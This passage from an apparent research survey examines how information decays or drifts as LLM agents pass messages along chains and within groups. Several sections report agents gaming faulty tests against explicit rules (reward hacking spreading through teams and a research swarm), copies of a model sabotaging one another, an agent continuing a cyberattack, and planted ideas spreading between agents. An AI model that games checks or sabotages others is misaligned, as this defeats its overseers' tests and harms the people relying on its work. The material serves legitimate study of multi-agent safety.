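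The first agent's instructions did not require it to copy out the question or the four options. If its analysis left out the options, a later agent could work out the right answer and still not know which letter to choose. Most of the drop in accuracy came at the first handover, with accuracy already down to 41.2% in the chain of two. The experiment is good evidence that a badly designed division of labour can ruin a result, but it only weakly indicates how fast information is lost when agents try to preserve it.

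Ao and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents passed on a probability for each of the four options. On a subset of 50 questions, this three-agent chain scored 75.2%, compared with 58.1% for prose. They attribute the improvement to the format of the message. However, the probabilities also let the first agent pass on its answer, which it could not do in the prose version.

Their mathematical result is more general than the experiment. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *M*₀ the original evidence and *M*₁, …, *M*ₗ the messages in a chain of *l* steps. Write *H*(*Y* | *M*) for the uncertainty about *Y* that an ideal reader of *M* would still have. Then

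*H*(*Y* | *M*ₗ) = *H*(*Y* | *M*₀) + Σ *I*(*Y*; *M*ₖ₋₁ | *M*ₖ), summed over *k* = 1, …, *l*.

Each term in the sum is the information about the answer that one message contained and the next did not. No term can be negative, so losses add up, and no agent can recover what an earlier one dropped unless it gets new evidence. A chain of perfect copiers loses nothing, however long it is, because every term is zero.

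The formula describes an ideal reader, but a real model may fail to use the information it receives. It may even do better with a later message that contains less information but states it more clearly. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates loss of information from failure to use it in controlled tasks, and reports that models can have difficulty using even complete messages. Accuracy at the end of a chain, the main measure in the MMLU experiment, combines both kinds of failure.

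### Handing over rules that agents had to work out

The first agent could copy the facts from Zeng's briefs, but agents on long projects also have to pass on what they have learned themselves. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu studied this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The player has to discover that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, and that one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it. Each player had one life, scored from 0 to 5, and then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next player, who faced the same rules from a different starting position.

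Liu compared chains of eight players with a single agent that played all eight lives and remembered them. The six models included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are much newer than the models in this section's other experiments. Over the last four lives, Astra averaged 4.12 points in the chains and 4.57 alone, and Sol averaged 3.77 in the chains and 4.41 alone. Players with no information scored about 2, so the chains did learn. But they learned more slowly than the lone agents, and the eighth player did about as well as a lone agent in its fourth life.

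The 300-character limit was not the main obstacle. Players who started with a note of that length written by the game's designer scored almost 5, so the rules fit within the limit and the models could use them. To find the cause, Liu varied what each note's writer could see and what the next player received. These are Sol's average scores on the ten games where its chains had fallen furthest behind the lone agent.

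| What the next player received | What the writer of the note could see | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| The agent's own memory of earlier lives | No note | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the full record did as well as an agent that had been present throughout, so replacing the agent did not lower scores. In the ten worst games, summarising the record once lowered scores by 0.82 points, and writing each summary from the previous one lowered them by another 1.82, about 70% of the total loss. That percentage may be too high, because a game could be among the ten worst partly through bad luck in the original chains, and any new chain would then tend to do better. Across all 56 games, where this problem doesn't arise, writing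 each summary from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

A grading model also checked each note against the list of true rules. When a rule was correct in one of Sol's notes, it was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. When a rule was missing, it appeared correctly in the next note 14% of the time. Astra's figures were 87% and 15%. At 89% per step, a rule in the first note has a 44% chance of appearing correctly in all seven that follow. These are strong models, so the loss probably comes from the task. The writer had to fit new observations into a short note and wasn't told to keep everything in the old one. But asking Sol to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one raised its score only from 1.65 to 1.98.

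The share of rules stated correctly rose to about 50% by the fifth note and then stayed there. The rates of loss and gain roughly explain this level. If a note contains a share *x* of the rules, the next one loses 11% of *x* and gains 14% of the rest. Ignoring the few rules stated wrongly, losses equal gains when 0.11*x* = 0.14(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 56%. A chain can therefore stop improving even though its agents keep discovering rules, because they lose others just as fast.

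A better model helps less here than it does with copying. Sol lost almost nothing in games that a lone agent solved within two lives, but it lost about a point in games that a lone agent took more than four lives to solve or never solved. The four weaker models lost points mostly in games that were easy for Sol and Astra. Stronger models make simple handovers reliable, but people then give them harder problems, where no single agent sees enough to reach the conclusion the next one needs.

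### Decay without attraction

Each of the four experiments measured how well chains preserved facts, document content, the right answer or a set of rules. None of them measured whether chains from different starting points became more alike. Attraction requires this convergence, whereas decay is the loss of information without movement towards a common end point.

Suppose the bakery agents accept whichever word they receive, "temporary" or "permanent", and send the wrong one 10% of the time. If both words are equally likely at the start, the original word carries one bit of information. About 0.53 bits remain after one step, 0.32 after two and less than 0.01 after ten. By then the current word reveals almost nothing about the original, but the chains have not converged on one word. Half of them have each word, and all of them keep switching. Attraction would occur if agents changed "permanent"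 to "temporary" more often than the reverse, because most chains would then end up with "temporary".

Attraction in a property always destroys information about that property. If every text ends with the same tone, for example, readers cannot infer a text's original tone from its final one. But a loss of information does not by itself show attraction. In the MMLU experiment, agents that guessed at random would score about 25%, and so would agents that always picked C, if the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. Only the agents that always picked C would have a common end point, so a score of 25% would not show whether there was attraction.

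The document scores also don't show whether documents become more alike. Two sets of accounts that both score 60 may have lost different entries and be no more similar than before. A researcher could check this with the published benchmark, which has about six starting documents for most fields, by using the same scoring programs to compare the six with one another before and after 20 edits. Documents that have lost most of their content may look alike just because they are short, so the comparison would also need chains in which software deletes the same amount at random.

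Altered content would be better evidence of drift toward an attractor than missing content. If wrong amounts in a ledger tended to become round numbers, or unusual names became common ones, the errors would have a direction. The strongest models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, so their documents are the best place to look for such patterns. The game notes are less useful for this because late notes stated only about 5% of the rules wrongly. They mostly omitted rules, which is what decay would produce.

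### Facts can survive while tone changes

Zeng's result has the opposite limitation, because a relay can preserve every fact and still change a text's tone or emphasis. "A fire in the flour store put two Mill Street bakery workers in hospital on Tuesday" and "The Mill Street bakery closed on Tuesday after a flour-store fire, and two workers went to hospital" would give the same answers to questions about the place, the day and the injured workers, though the first stresses the injuries and the second the closure. Moving a safety warning from the first line of a brief to the last would not lower its score either.

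Uncertainty can also disappear without being counted as a factual error if the questions don't ask about it. For example, the answer to "When is the deadline?" is "Friday" whether the message says "probably Friday" or "Friday".

In other chains, the tone can change while much of the content stays. In the telephone-game experiment, the veteran's angry comment became a formal letter but still ended the friendship. Zeng's briefs could not show such a change because they came from plain templates and had little tone to begin with.

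An experimenter could combine the two kinds of test by writing an urgent and a calm version of each brief, with identical facts, then scoring facts and tone at every step. If the versions converged in tone while nearly all the facts survived, the chain would have an attractor that checking only the facts would miss.

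## Whether an organization of agents amplifies what no agent holds strongly

A company run by AI agents would contain many chains. Agents that do the work would report to agents that supervise them, and the supervisors' summaries would go on to agents that make decisions. Such a company might act on a disposition too weak to notice in any one of its agents. The argument for this has five premises:

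1. Each agent slightly shifts the content of what it passes on.
2. The shifts share a direction.
3. Each agent works from the last message and not from the source.
4. Nothing outside the chain corrects the shifts.
5. The text that comes out governs what the organization does.

If all five conditions hold, the organization's actions come to reflect the agents' shared disposition more and the original evidence less. This requires only accumulation and replacement, not exaggeration. The organization can make a serious mistake even if its final report is no more extreme than what one agent would have written unprompted.

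### A risk report on its way up

Suppose an inspection agent at a chemical company finds a corroded valve and reports it. Five more agents, from the area office to the chief executive's staff, summarise the report in turn, each working from the previous version. A careful reader would rate the urgency of the first report at 80 out of 100. Without a report, any of these agents would describe a typical fault with an urgency of 30, and each rewrite moves the urgency a tenth of the way from its current value towards 30. Company policy is to stop production if the final report's urgency is 60 or more.

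| Writer | Text | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Valve 7 is badly corroded and will probably fail. Stop the line now. | 80.0 |
| Area office | Valve 7 is badly corroded and will probably fail. The line should stop at once. | 75.0 |
| Plant | Valve 7 is corroded and likely to fail. The line should stop soon. | 70.5 |
| Division | Valve 7 is corroded and may fail. We recommend stopping the line soon. | 66.5 |
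| Safety department | Corrosion on valve 7 could lead to failure. We suggest stopping the line. | 62.8 |
| Executive staff | Corrosion on valve 7 carries some risk of failure. Stopping the line is an option. | 59.5 |

The final report's urgency falls just short of 60, so production continues. But any of the five agents would have written a report with an urgency of 75 if it had received the inspector's report directly, and production would have stopped. No agent lowered the urgency by more than 5 points. Every version would pass a check of which valve was faulty and what the fault was.

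The agents in this example make serious faults sound less alarming and trivial ones more alarming. A report of a trivial fault that starts at 10 would reach the top at about 18, and the gap between the serious fault and the trivial one would shrink from 70 points to 41. This is attraction in the sense of the telephone-game experiment.

The result depends heavily on the agents shifting the urgency in the same direction. Suppose each agent instead raised or lowered it by 5 points at random. The final report would then fall below 60 only if all five agents lowered it, which is a 1 in 32 chance. Shifts of size *d* in the same direction add up to *nd* after *n* steps, whereas shifts in random directions typically add up to about √*n* × *d*. Over 100 steps, the total is about ten times as large when the shifts share a direction as when they are random.

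### What human hierarchies lose

Economists described a similar problem in human organizations in the 1960s. Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that officials have some room to depart from their orders, so a large bureaucracy does many things that nobody at the top wants. He called this "bureaucratic free enterprise". Anthony Downs wrote in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that authority leaks away from one level to the next.

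In the same year, Oliver Williamson built the loss into a model of the firm, in which each level carries out a fixed fraction of what the level above intended. If that fraction is 90%, about 48% (0.9⁷) of the original intention remains after seven levels. Williamson used the model to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He illustrated the loss with one of Bartlett's chains, in which a drawing of an owl turned into a cat as one person after another redrew it.

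The 48% figure measures lost control, but not what replaces the lost intent. Suppose each level's work reflects 90% the instruction it received and 10% its own aim. After seven levels, the original instruction accounts for 48% of the result and the levels' own aims for 52%. The last level contributes 10%, but the first contributes only about 5% because later levels dilute its contribution. If the seven aims are unrelated, none accounts for more than 10%, and the leader's instruction remains by far the largest single influence. If all seven levels share the same aim, that aim accounts for 52% and outweighs the leader's instruction.

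Tullock's free enterprise resembles the case of unrelated aims, since each official pursues something different. Downs also described a shared direction, arguing that officials who report to their superiors exaggerate information that makes them look good and play down the rest. Every level has that motive, so good news should become more exaggerated on its way up. Williamson's illustration, in which a drawing of an Egyptian owl becomes a cat, has a direction too, because a cat is more familiar to draw. His fraction, however, measures only how much is lost.

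Human officials differ in their interests, training and loyalties, which limits how much their departures from orders add up. Copies of one language model may have much more in common. The comparison with human hierarchies makes the loss of control plausible, but only experiments on agents can show whether they depart from orders in the same direction.

### Shifts that a single test can miss

Agents can pass on content almost unchanged, which is an objection to the premise that every agent shifts it. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost no facts over six steps when instructed to copy them exactly. But agents in a company would also summarise, compare and recommend, and a text's tone can change even when its facts stay the same. Developers may also miss some shifts when they test single answers.

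Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, looked for shifts of this kind in echo chambers. They told pairs of agents to hold the same strong view on one of eight US political topics, such as gun control, and to discuss it for 20 messages. Agents that already agree give each other no reason to change their minds, so the researchers treated any move to the other side as bias. They tested nine models from 2024 or earlier and ran 50 conversations for each combination of topic, political side and model.

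They also questioned single agents with the same assigned views. Most of these agents answered in line with their assignment, although Gemma 1.1 and GPT-3.5 leaned liberal. In conversation, agents assigned conservative views often wrote messages supporting the liberal side, while the reverse was much rarer. When conservative Mixtral agents discussed climate change, 92% of the conversations included a message supporting the liberal side.

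The two tests gave different results partly because Coppolillo and colleagues scored them differently. They averaged ten answers for the questionnaire but took the largest deviation in each conversation. If 5% of responses strayed in both tests, the questionnaire average would barely move, but 64% of 20-message conversations would contain at least one stray message. A stray message could also have lasting effects, because the software rewrote an agent's instructions to match the opinion that a judge model had detected. A second judge model confirmed the liberal moves in the Mixtral conversations, but it also found conservative moves in 30% of the conversations between liberal agents, where the first had found none. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the lean towards liberal positions than on its existence.

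The agents in these conversations could see all the earlier messages, so the conversations were not transmission chains. The best interpretation is that the model's own leaning replaced the view it was supposed to defend. There is little sign that more agents made the effect stronger. A liberal move occurred in 92% of Mixtral conversations with two agents, 96% with five and 86% with ten. In most models, the moves began within a few messages. Coppolillo and colleagues did not compare the messages with what the models would write without an assigned view, so the experiment can't show exaggeration.

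### Copies that lean the same way

Agents may also push in different directions and cancel one another out. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* describes agents that split into left-leaning and right-leaning camps and increasingly talked to their own side. A company could use models from several developers. In Ko and Geiping's debates, models from different developers kept many of their differences.

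Many companies will probably run copies of one model, however, and these copies can behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a video game at the same moment. Eighteen of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked another group to create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program.

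These examples support the premise that copies lean in the same direction, but not the claim that a group strengthens that lean. The groups were not chains, and the agents' similar choices are not amplification in any of the three senses. If 60% of agents pick the same name from countless possibilities, each agent has a strong disposition to pick it, which a developer could discover by running a single agent 30 times.

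#### A preference that first choices do not reveal

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) provides the best evidence that a group can favour something its members do not. In its experiments, 24 copies of a model played a naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt included the results of its last five games but did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger population. In three of the four models tested, populations agreed on one letter by the 15th round.

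Agreement was expected because matching earns points, but some letters unexpectedly won much more often than others. If agents have no preference between two letters, each should win about half of the runs, as in neutral drift. With no earlier games in memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 tries, not significantly different from half. Yet its populations favoured M so strongly that they abandoned an established agreement on Q without outside intervention.

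The published probabilities show where this preference comes from. They cover the eight most likely histories after two games, which form four mirror-image pairs. For each pair, an agent with no preference would have the same percentage in both columns.

| Agent's last two games | Adopts or keeps M if its last partner chose M | Adopts or keeps Q if its last partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 85% | 45% |
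| A success, then a failure | 94% | 84% |
| A failure, then a success | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two successes | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Every row favours M. On average across the eight histories, an agent chooses M 56% of the time in its third game. That makes M more common in later games, where success with M reinforces it.

A single agent therefore already has the preference once its prompt contains two failed games, and the gap between 85% and 45% is substantial, so the group did not create the preference from nothing. It went unnoticed because single agents are usually tested with an empty memory. This weakens the claim that a group amplifies what no agent holds strongly, but it makes the practical problem worse, because a developer would have to guess which histories to test.

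Agents in a naming game remember past games and meet many partners, so the game is not a transmission chain. It does show exaggeration if the baseline is an agent's first choice. Critics objected that the behaviour could result from data leakage, since the models may have learned about such experiments in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to this objection. Leakage might explain why agents agree on a letter, but it doesn't readily explain why they prefer M to Q.

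#### The effect of group size

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with pairs of socially loaded words. They recorded how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly.

GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African". "African" won 60% of runs in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and practically all of them in groups of 1,000. In small groups, early luck can decide the outcome before a slight preference has much effect. Luck averages out in large groups, so the same preference decides the outcome every time. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents for one pair of words in Llama 3.1 to about 10,000 for another in Qwen.

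Groups did not always strengthen their members' initial preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Testing agents' first choices can therefore mispredict even the direction of a group's bias. Flint and colleagues point out that such a bias is internal to the game and is not misalignment with human values.

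#### Groups stuck on the side they lean against

Conformity can also keep a group away from its members' own preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinions and asked for its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most answers closely followed the formula

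*P* = ½ [1 + tanh *β*(*m* + *h*)].

Here *P* is the probability that the agent chooses opinion A, and *m* is the share of the group that holds A minus the share that holds B. *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own bias towards A.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. A large group that starts evenly divided exaggerates this bias and ends with about 99% of its agents on A. But if fewer than about 28% of the agents start on A, a group with the same bias exaggerates the opposite opinion, ending with about 94% on B and staying there for a very long time.

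For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where this can happen. On one topic, adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion moved a group of 50 to the other side, and the group stayed there after those agents were removed. On another topic, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. These groups were not chains either, because every agent saw the whole group's opinions. An agent in a simple chain sees only one message, so it cannot follow a majority. When agents can see what most others think, the group's starting point may matter more than the agents' shared disposition.

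### Agents that can see the source

Agents in a company do not always work only from the last message. They can often open the original file, and the game-playing agents in Liu's experiment lost much less when their notes came from the full record. However, agents with access to the source may still give more weight to what other agents have done.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments on programming tasks. Each task had one faulty automatic test that honest work could not pass. Every agent's prompt contained the task and a rule against cheating to get past the test. Most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

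When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's rule-breaking solution marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted example raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. But Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted example.

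Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent broke the rule in every round, and none of the work was labelled. The share of other agents that broke the rule rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. It was 44% among agents with at least one rule-breaking neighbour and 2% among the rest. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions to justify continuing a real cyberattack.

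The teams show exaggeration compared with lone agents, but an agent that sees an accepted example also learns that there is a way past the test and that the system tolerates it. Even among agents that had seen no teammate's work, 30 of 68 broke the rule when the instructions said that work passing the tests would count as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The disposition was therefore weak only in agents that had no reason to think the system would accept such work.

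Agents in these networks saw several neighbours' work as well as the original task, so the networks were not chains. In the condition closest to a step in a chain, one agent solved a problem and wrote notes, and a fresh agent then tackled a new problem with only those notes. The second agent broke the rule 39% of the time if the first had seen an accepted example and 32% if it had not. With 168 agents in each group, the margin of error is about ten points, so the notes may have passed on a modest effect or none. When the same agent continued to the new problem in one conversation, the figures were 70% and 32%. Most of the tendency evidently depended on the history in the prompt and did not pass through written notes.

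*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a true chain. Its agents met briefly, exchanged messages and lost their context before the next meeting. Ideas the researchers planted could still spread, though harmful ones spread less well than benign ones, and newer models were mostly harder to influence. The ideas came from outside and included instructions to pass them on, so their spread is transmission rather than amplification of something the agents already leaned towards. Themes of consciousness and persistence recurred in the planted messages almost regardless of the idea, but a language model had helped refine those messages, so the themes may reflect that model's tendencies more than those of the agents receiving them.

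Even when a group's members together have all the evidence, they may never discuss the decisive part. Anthropic gave groups of four agents facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36%. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time. The agents talked freely instead of passing messages along a chain, and their mistakes came from how the facts were distributed, not from a shared disposition. But a real company divides information in much the same way, so its agents may lose what only one of them knows even without a relay.

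### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Reviewers, such as a company's managers and auditors, can correct these shifts only if they notice the problem and the other agents respond. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewing agent rejected all but one of 172 rule-breaking solutions. But the rejected work stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it there broke the rule too. Timing also mattered. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents broke the rule if the system had not labelled the earlier work, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

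Agents can also lack the power to correct others. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes a group of 100 research agents in which a method for faking solutions spread through a shared library. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no means of enforcement. Within 27 minutes, agents had faked solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

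A manager built from the same model as its subordinate may not notice the subordinate's mistakes. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. It had given too many discounts, so Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which gave away the full price. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

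Anthropic attributes the shared weaknesses to both agents running on the same underlying model. Cash provided some check, refusing more than 100 requests, but a reviewer that shares a writer's disposition will tend to approve the shifts that disposition produces. Written procedures helped more. Claudius's offers became more realistic when Anthropic required it to research prices and delivery times before answering customers.

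### From a text to an action

Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that two agents, Claudius and Cash, had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", and Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement. They described takings of $527 as the result of a mission across four continents. Anthropic compared the episode to the "spiritual bliss" state, so something like that state can occur between agents that have a business to run.

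These exchanges were a conversation rather than a transmission chain. They look like exaggeration because each message praised the last in grander terms, but Anthropic did not compare them with what one agent would write if left alone all night. Firmer prompts mostly stopped the exchanges. The agents' disposition dominated their messages, but Anthropic reports no price or order that changed as a result, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the second phase of the project went on.

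The risk is greater when software acts automatically on what agents write, especially if it uses a fixed threshold. Return to the chemical company, but suppose the chain is so long that almost nothing of the original report remains. Each agent's text reflects 90% the message it received and 10% its own view of how urgent such faults are. These views average 30 but vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20. The final reports also average 30, but their standard deviation is only

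20 × √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 4.6,

because each report blends the views of many agents.

Suppose the company acts on any report above 40. If the views follow a normal distribution, a single agent with no evidence would trigger action 31% of the time, but the chain would do so less than 2% of the time. The chain's average report is no more extreme than a single agent's, but the company almost never acts, so a weak shared leaning has become an almost fixed policy. This is a limiting case, since about 59% of the original signal remains after five levels and most companies have far fewer than the 40 or so levels needed to erase it. Long-running agents that repeatedly summarise their own work could more easily reach 40 rounds.

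In another of Anthropic's tests, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. In a separate test, agents shared a system that ran jobs, and so many of them checked it constantly that one run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. A habit that is harmless in one agent can overload a system when every copy of that agent has it, even though the habit is no stronger in any of them.

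Another test did produce escalation. Three copies of a model each had orders to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They soon concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose and responded with sabotage. Each response was more aggressive than the one before it, which is the condition for exaggeration in a conversation. But the cause was a conflict between their instructions, not a weak leaning they all shared. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

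## What weakens or stops the drift

At the chemical company, production continued because five agents in a row each worked from the previous agent's summary. The last agent could have restored the urgency to 75 by opening the inspector's report. Other remedies have had mixed results. An instruction to copy exactly preserved the facts in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, and a quality filter slowed the losses in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. However, 13 kinds of intervention failed to broaden conversations between models. Access to the original evidence looks more promising, although it removes some kinds of drift much better than others.

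### Agents that reread the evidence

The most direct test is in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, where Hsu, Ku and Chen used 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall 31 legislators and a mayor. In each case, three agents in turn rated whether the official should be recalled, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour), and each passed its stance, its confidence and a short reason to the next. All three also read the same Wikipedia articles and Facebook posts by the official. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six of the nine line-ups used all three models in different orders, and the other three each used a single model.

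In some chains, the first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, 80% of them in favour of recall. Hsu and colleagues compared these chains with matched chains without comments. The comments moved the first agent's stance by 0.171 towards recall. The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, so two handovers removed 54% of it. When all three agents could see the comments, the later agents ended up 0.032 further towards recall.

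The experimenters also knew what stance each model took from the official evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handovers, the inherited stance differed from the receiver's own reading, and receivers moved an average of 24% of the way back to that reading, which is called re-anchoring. Receivers kept the inherited stance in 58% of these handovers and returned fully to their own reading in 22%, and those full returns account for nearly all of the average. Receivers kept a stance more often when it came from another copy of the same model (76%) than when it came from a different model (53%).

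The prompt encouraged re-anchoring by describing the inherited judgement as "for reference only" and instructing the agent to form its own from the evidence. An agent told to build on a colleague's work might re-anchor less.

Withholding the reasons weakened the comments' influence further. Later agents shifted from their model's own reading of the evidence by an average of 0.097 when they received the full message, 0.067 when they received only the reason, and 0.021 when they received only the stance and confidence. Agents evidently gave little weight to a number without a reason. The reasons may still have conveyed the stance in words, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments or loaded phrasing influenced the agents.

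Leaving out reasons is a poor general rule, however, because every agent in this experiment already had the evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* gives an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each agent alone puts the chance of a match at 50%. If they exchange only those probabilities, they learn nothing, although the two facts together would show whether the connectors match.

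Three steps are also too few to show where the shift ends. The figures are equally consistent with a shift that fades ever more slowly to zero and one that levels off at about 0.06, roughly a third of its original size. Hsu and colleagues claim only that agents move back towards their own reading, not all the way to it. They did not compare a chain with a single agent on time, token use or accuracy.

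### A simple model of re-anchoring

A small extension of the earlier models shows what regular rereading could do in a longer chain. Let *A* be the attractor, *E* the value that the evidence supports and *x*ₙ the value after *n* steps. Each rewrite keeps a fraction *s* of the distance from the attractor, and the agent then moves a fraction *w* of the way back to the evidence:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *wE* + (1 − *w*)[*s* *x*ₙ + (1 − *s*)*A*].

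Setting *x*ₙ₊₁ equal to *x*ₙ gives the long-run value

*L* = [*wE* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)*A*] / [1 − (1 − *w*)*s*].

Suppose the attractor is at 1, the evidence supports 0 and each rewrite moves the text a tenth of the way to the attractor, so that *s* = 0.9. Without rereading, *w* is 0 and the chain ends at 1. With *w* = 0.24, it ends at 0.076/0.316, or about 0.24, which matches *w* only by coincidence. This example is only an illustration, because *w* is the only value that comes from an experiment, and it averages over agents that mostly either copied or went all the way back.

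| Weight on the evidence (*w*) | Long-run value if each rewrite moves 10% towards the attractor | Long-run value if each rewrite moves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Modest rereading can hold back a weak pull because both act at every step. If agents reread the evidence only at every fifth step, with *w* still at 0.24 and a 10% pull, the value eventually cycles between 0.56 and 0.71. Rereading also makes inherited influence fade faster. With rereading at every step and *w* = 0.24, about 15% of an initial displacement remains after five steps, compared with 59% without rereading.

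### When the reader shares the bias

The model assumes that agents read the evidence correctly. If their shared disposition also affects this reading, so that they take the evidence to support 0.3 when it supports 0, the chain with *w* = 0.24 ends at 0.47. Even agents that ignored the inherited message and relied entirely on the source would end at 0.3. Re-anchoring therefore removes the influence of earlier messages better than it removes a disposition that affects how every agent reads the source.

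Before seeing any comments in the recall experiment, all three models leaned against recall, by 0.18 on average and by 0.36 for GPT-4.1. This lean might be a fair reading of the evidence or a disposition of the models, and we can't tell which because the question has no agreed answer. Hsu and colleagues also did not rule out that agents were returning to a model's usual stance rather than to its reading of the particular case.

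An experiment with people shows that rereading may also fail for another reason. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 chains in which people passed on information about nuclear energy or food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced positive and negative statements. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message, while in the other the sixth person also received the original articles.

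Rereading the articles reduced the rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20%. But messages about nuclear energy had become more negative along the chains, and those from people who had the articles were not significantly less negative than the rest. Only seven chains were about nuclear energy, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

A biased reading of the articles cannot fully explain this, because the first people in the chains read the same articles and wrote less negative messages. The inherited message must have influenced what the sixth person took from the articles or chose to pass on. In the model's terms, *w* was high for accuracy and low for tone. An agent could likewise use the source to correct a wrong figure and still keep the alarming or reassuring tone of the message it received.

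### When the record is long

In the game chains of *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, most of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss disappeared when the writer of each note could read the full record. In the ten games where each model's chains had lost the most, the same change recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model that was also worse at summarising a full record. Agents on long projects may not have room for all the original evidence.

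Yibo Liu therefore recommends storing the record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. He says this uses storage rather than context, but each writer still has to read the record. Over eight lives, the writers would read 36 records, compared with eight if each read only its own, and the ratio grows with the length of the chain.

If nobody can keep the record, a longer note is the next best option. Sol's chains scored 1.65 points with 300-character notes and 3.83 with 1,500-character notes, but did no better with 3,000. Improving the instruction instead of lengthening the note did not help. Sol scored 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of what the player had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what remained open.

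### Checks between agents

A less demanding approach compares only selected claims with the source. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested this on a chain of four agents that answered questions about company accounts. The first agent extracted figures, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it for consistency without seeing the source. After the first step, the experimenters planted 346 false figures, mostly dollar amounts off by 15–40%.

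Without any checks, 60.7% of the false figures survived in the final report. When a program compared figures with reference values after every handover and told the next agent about errors, 16.2% survived. With a single check at the end, 58.4% survived.

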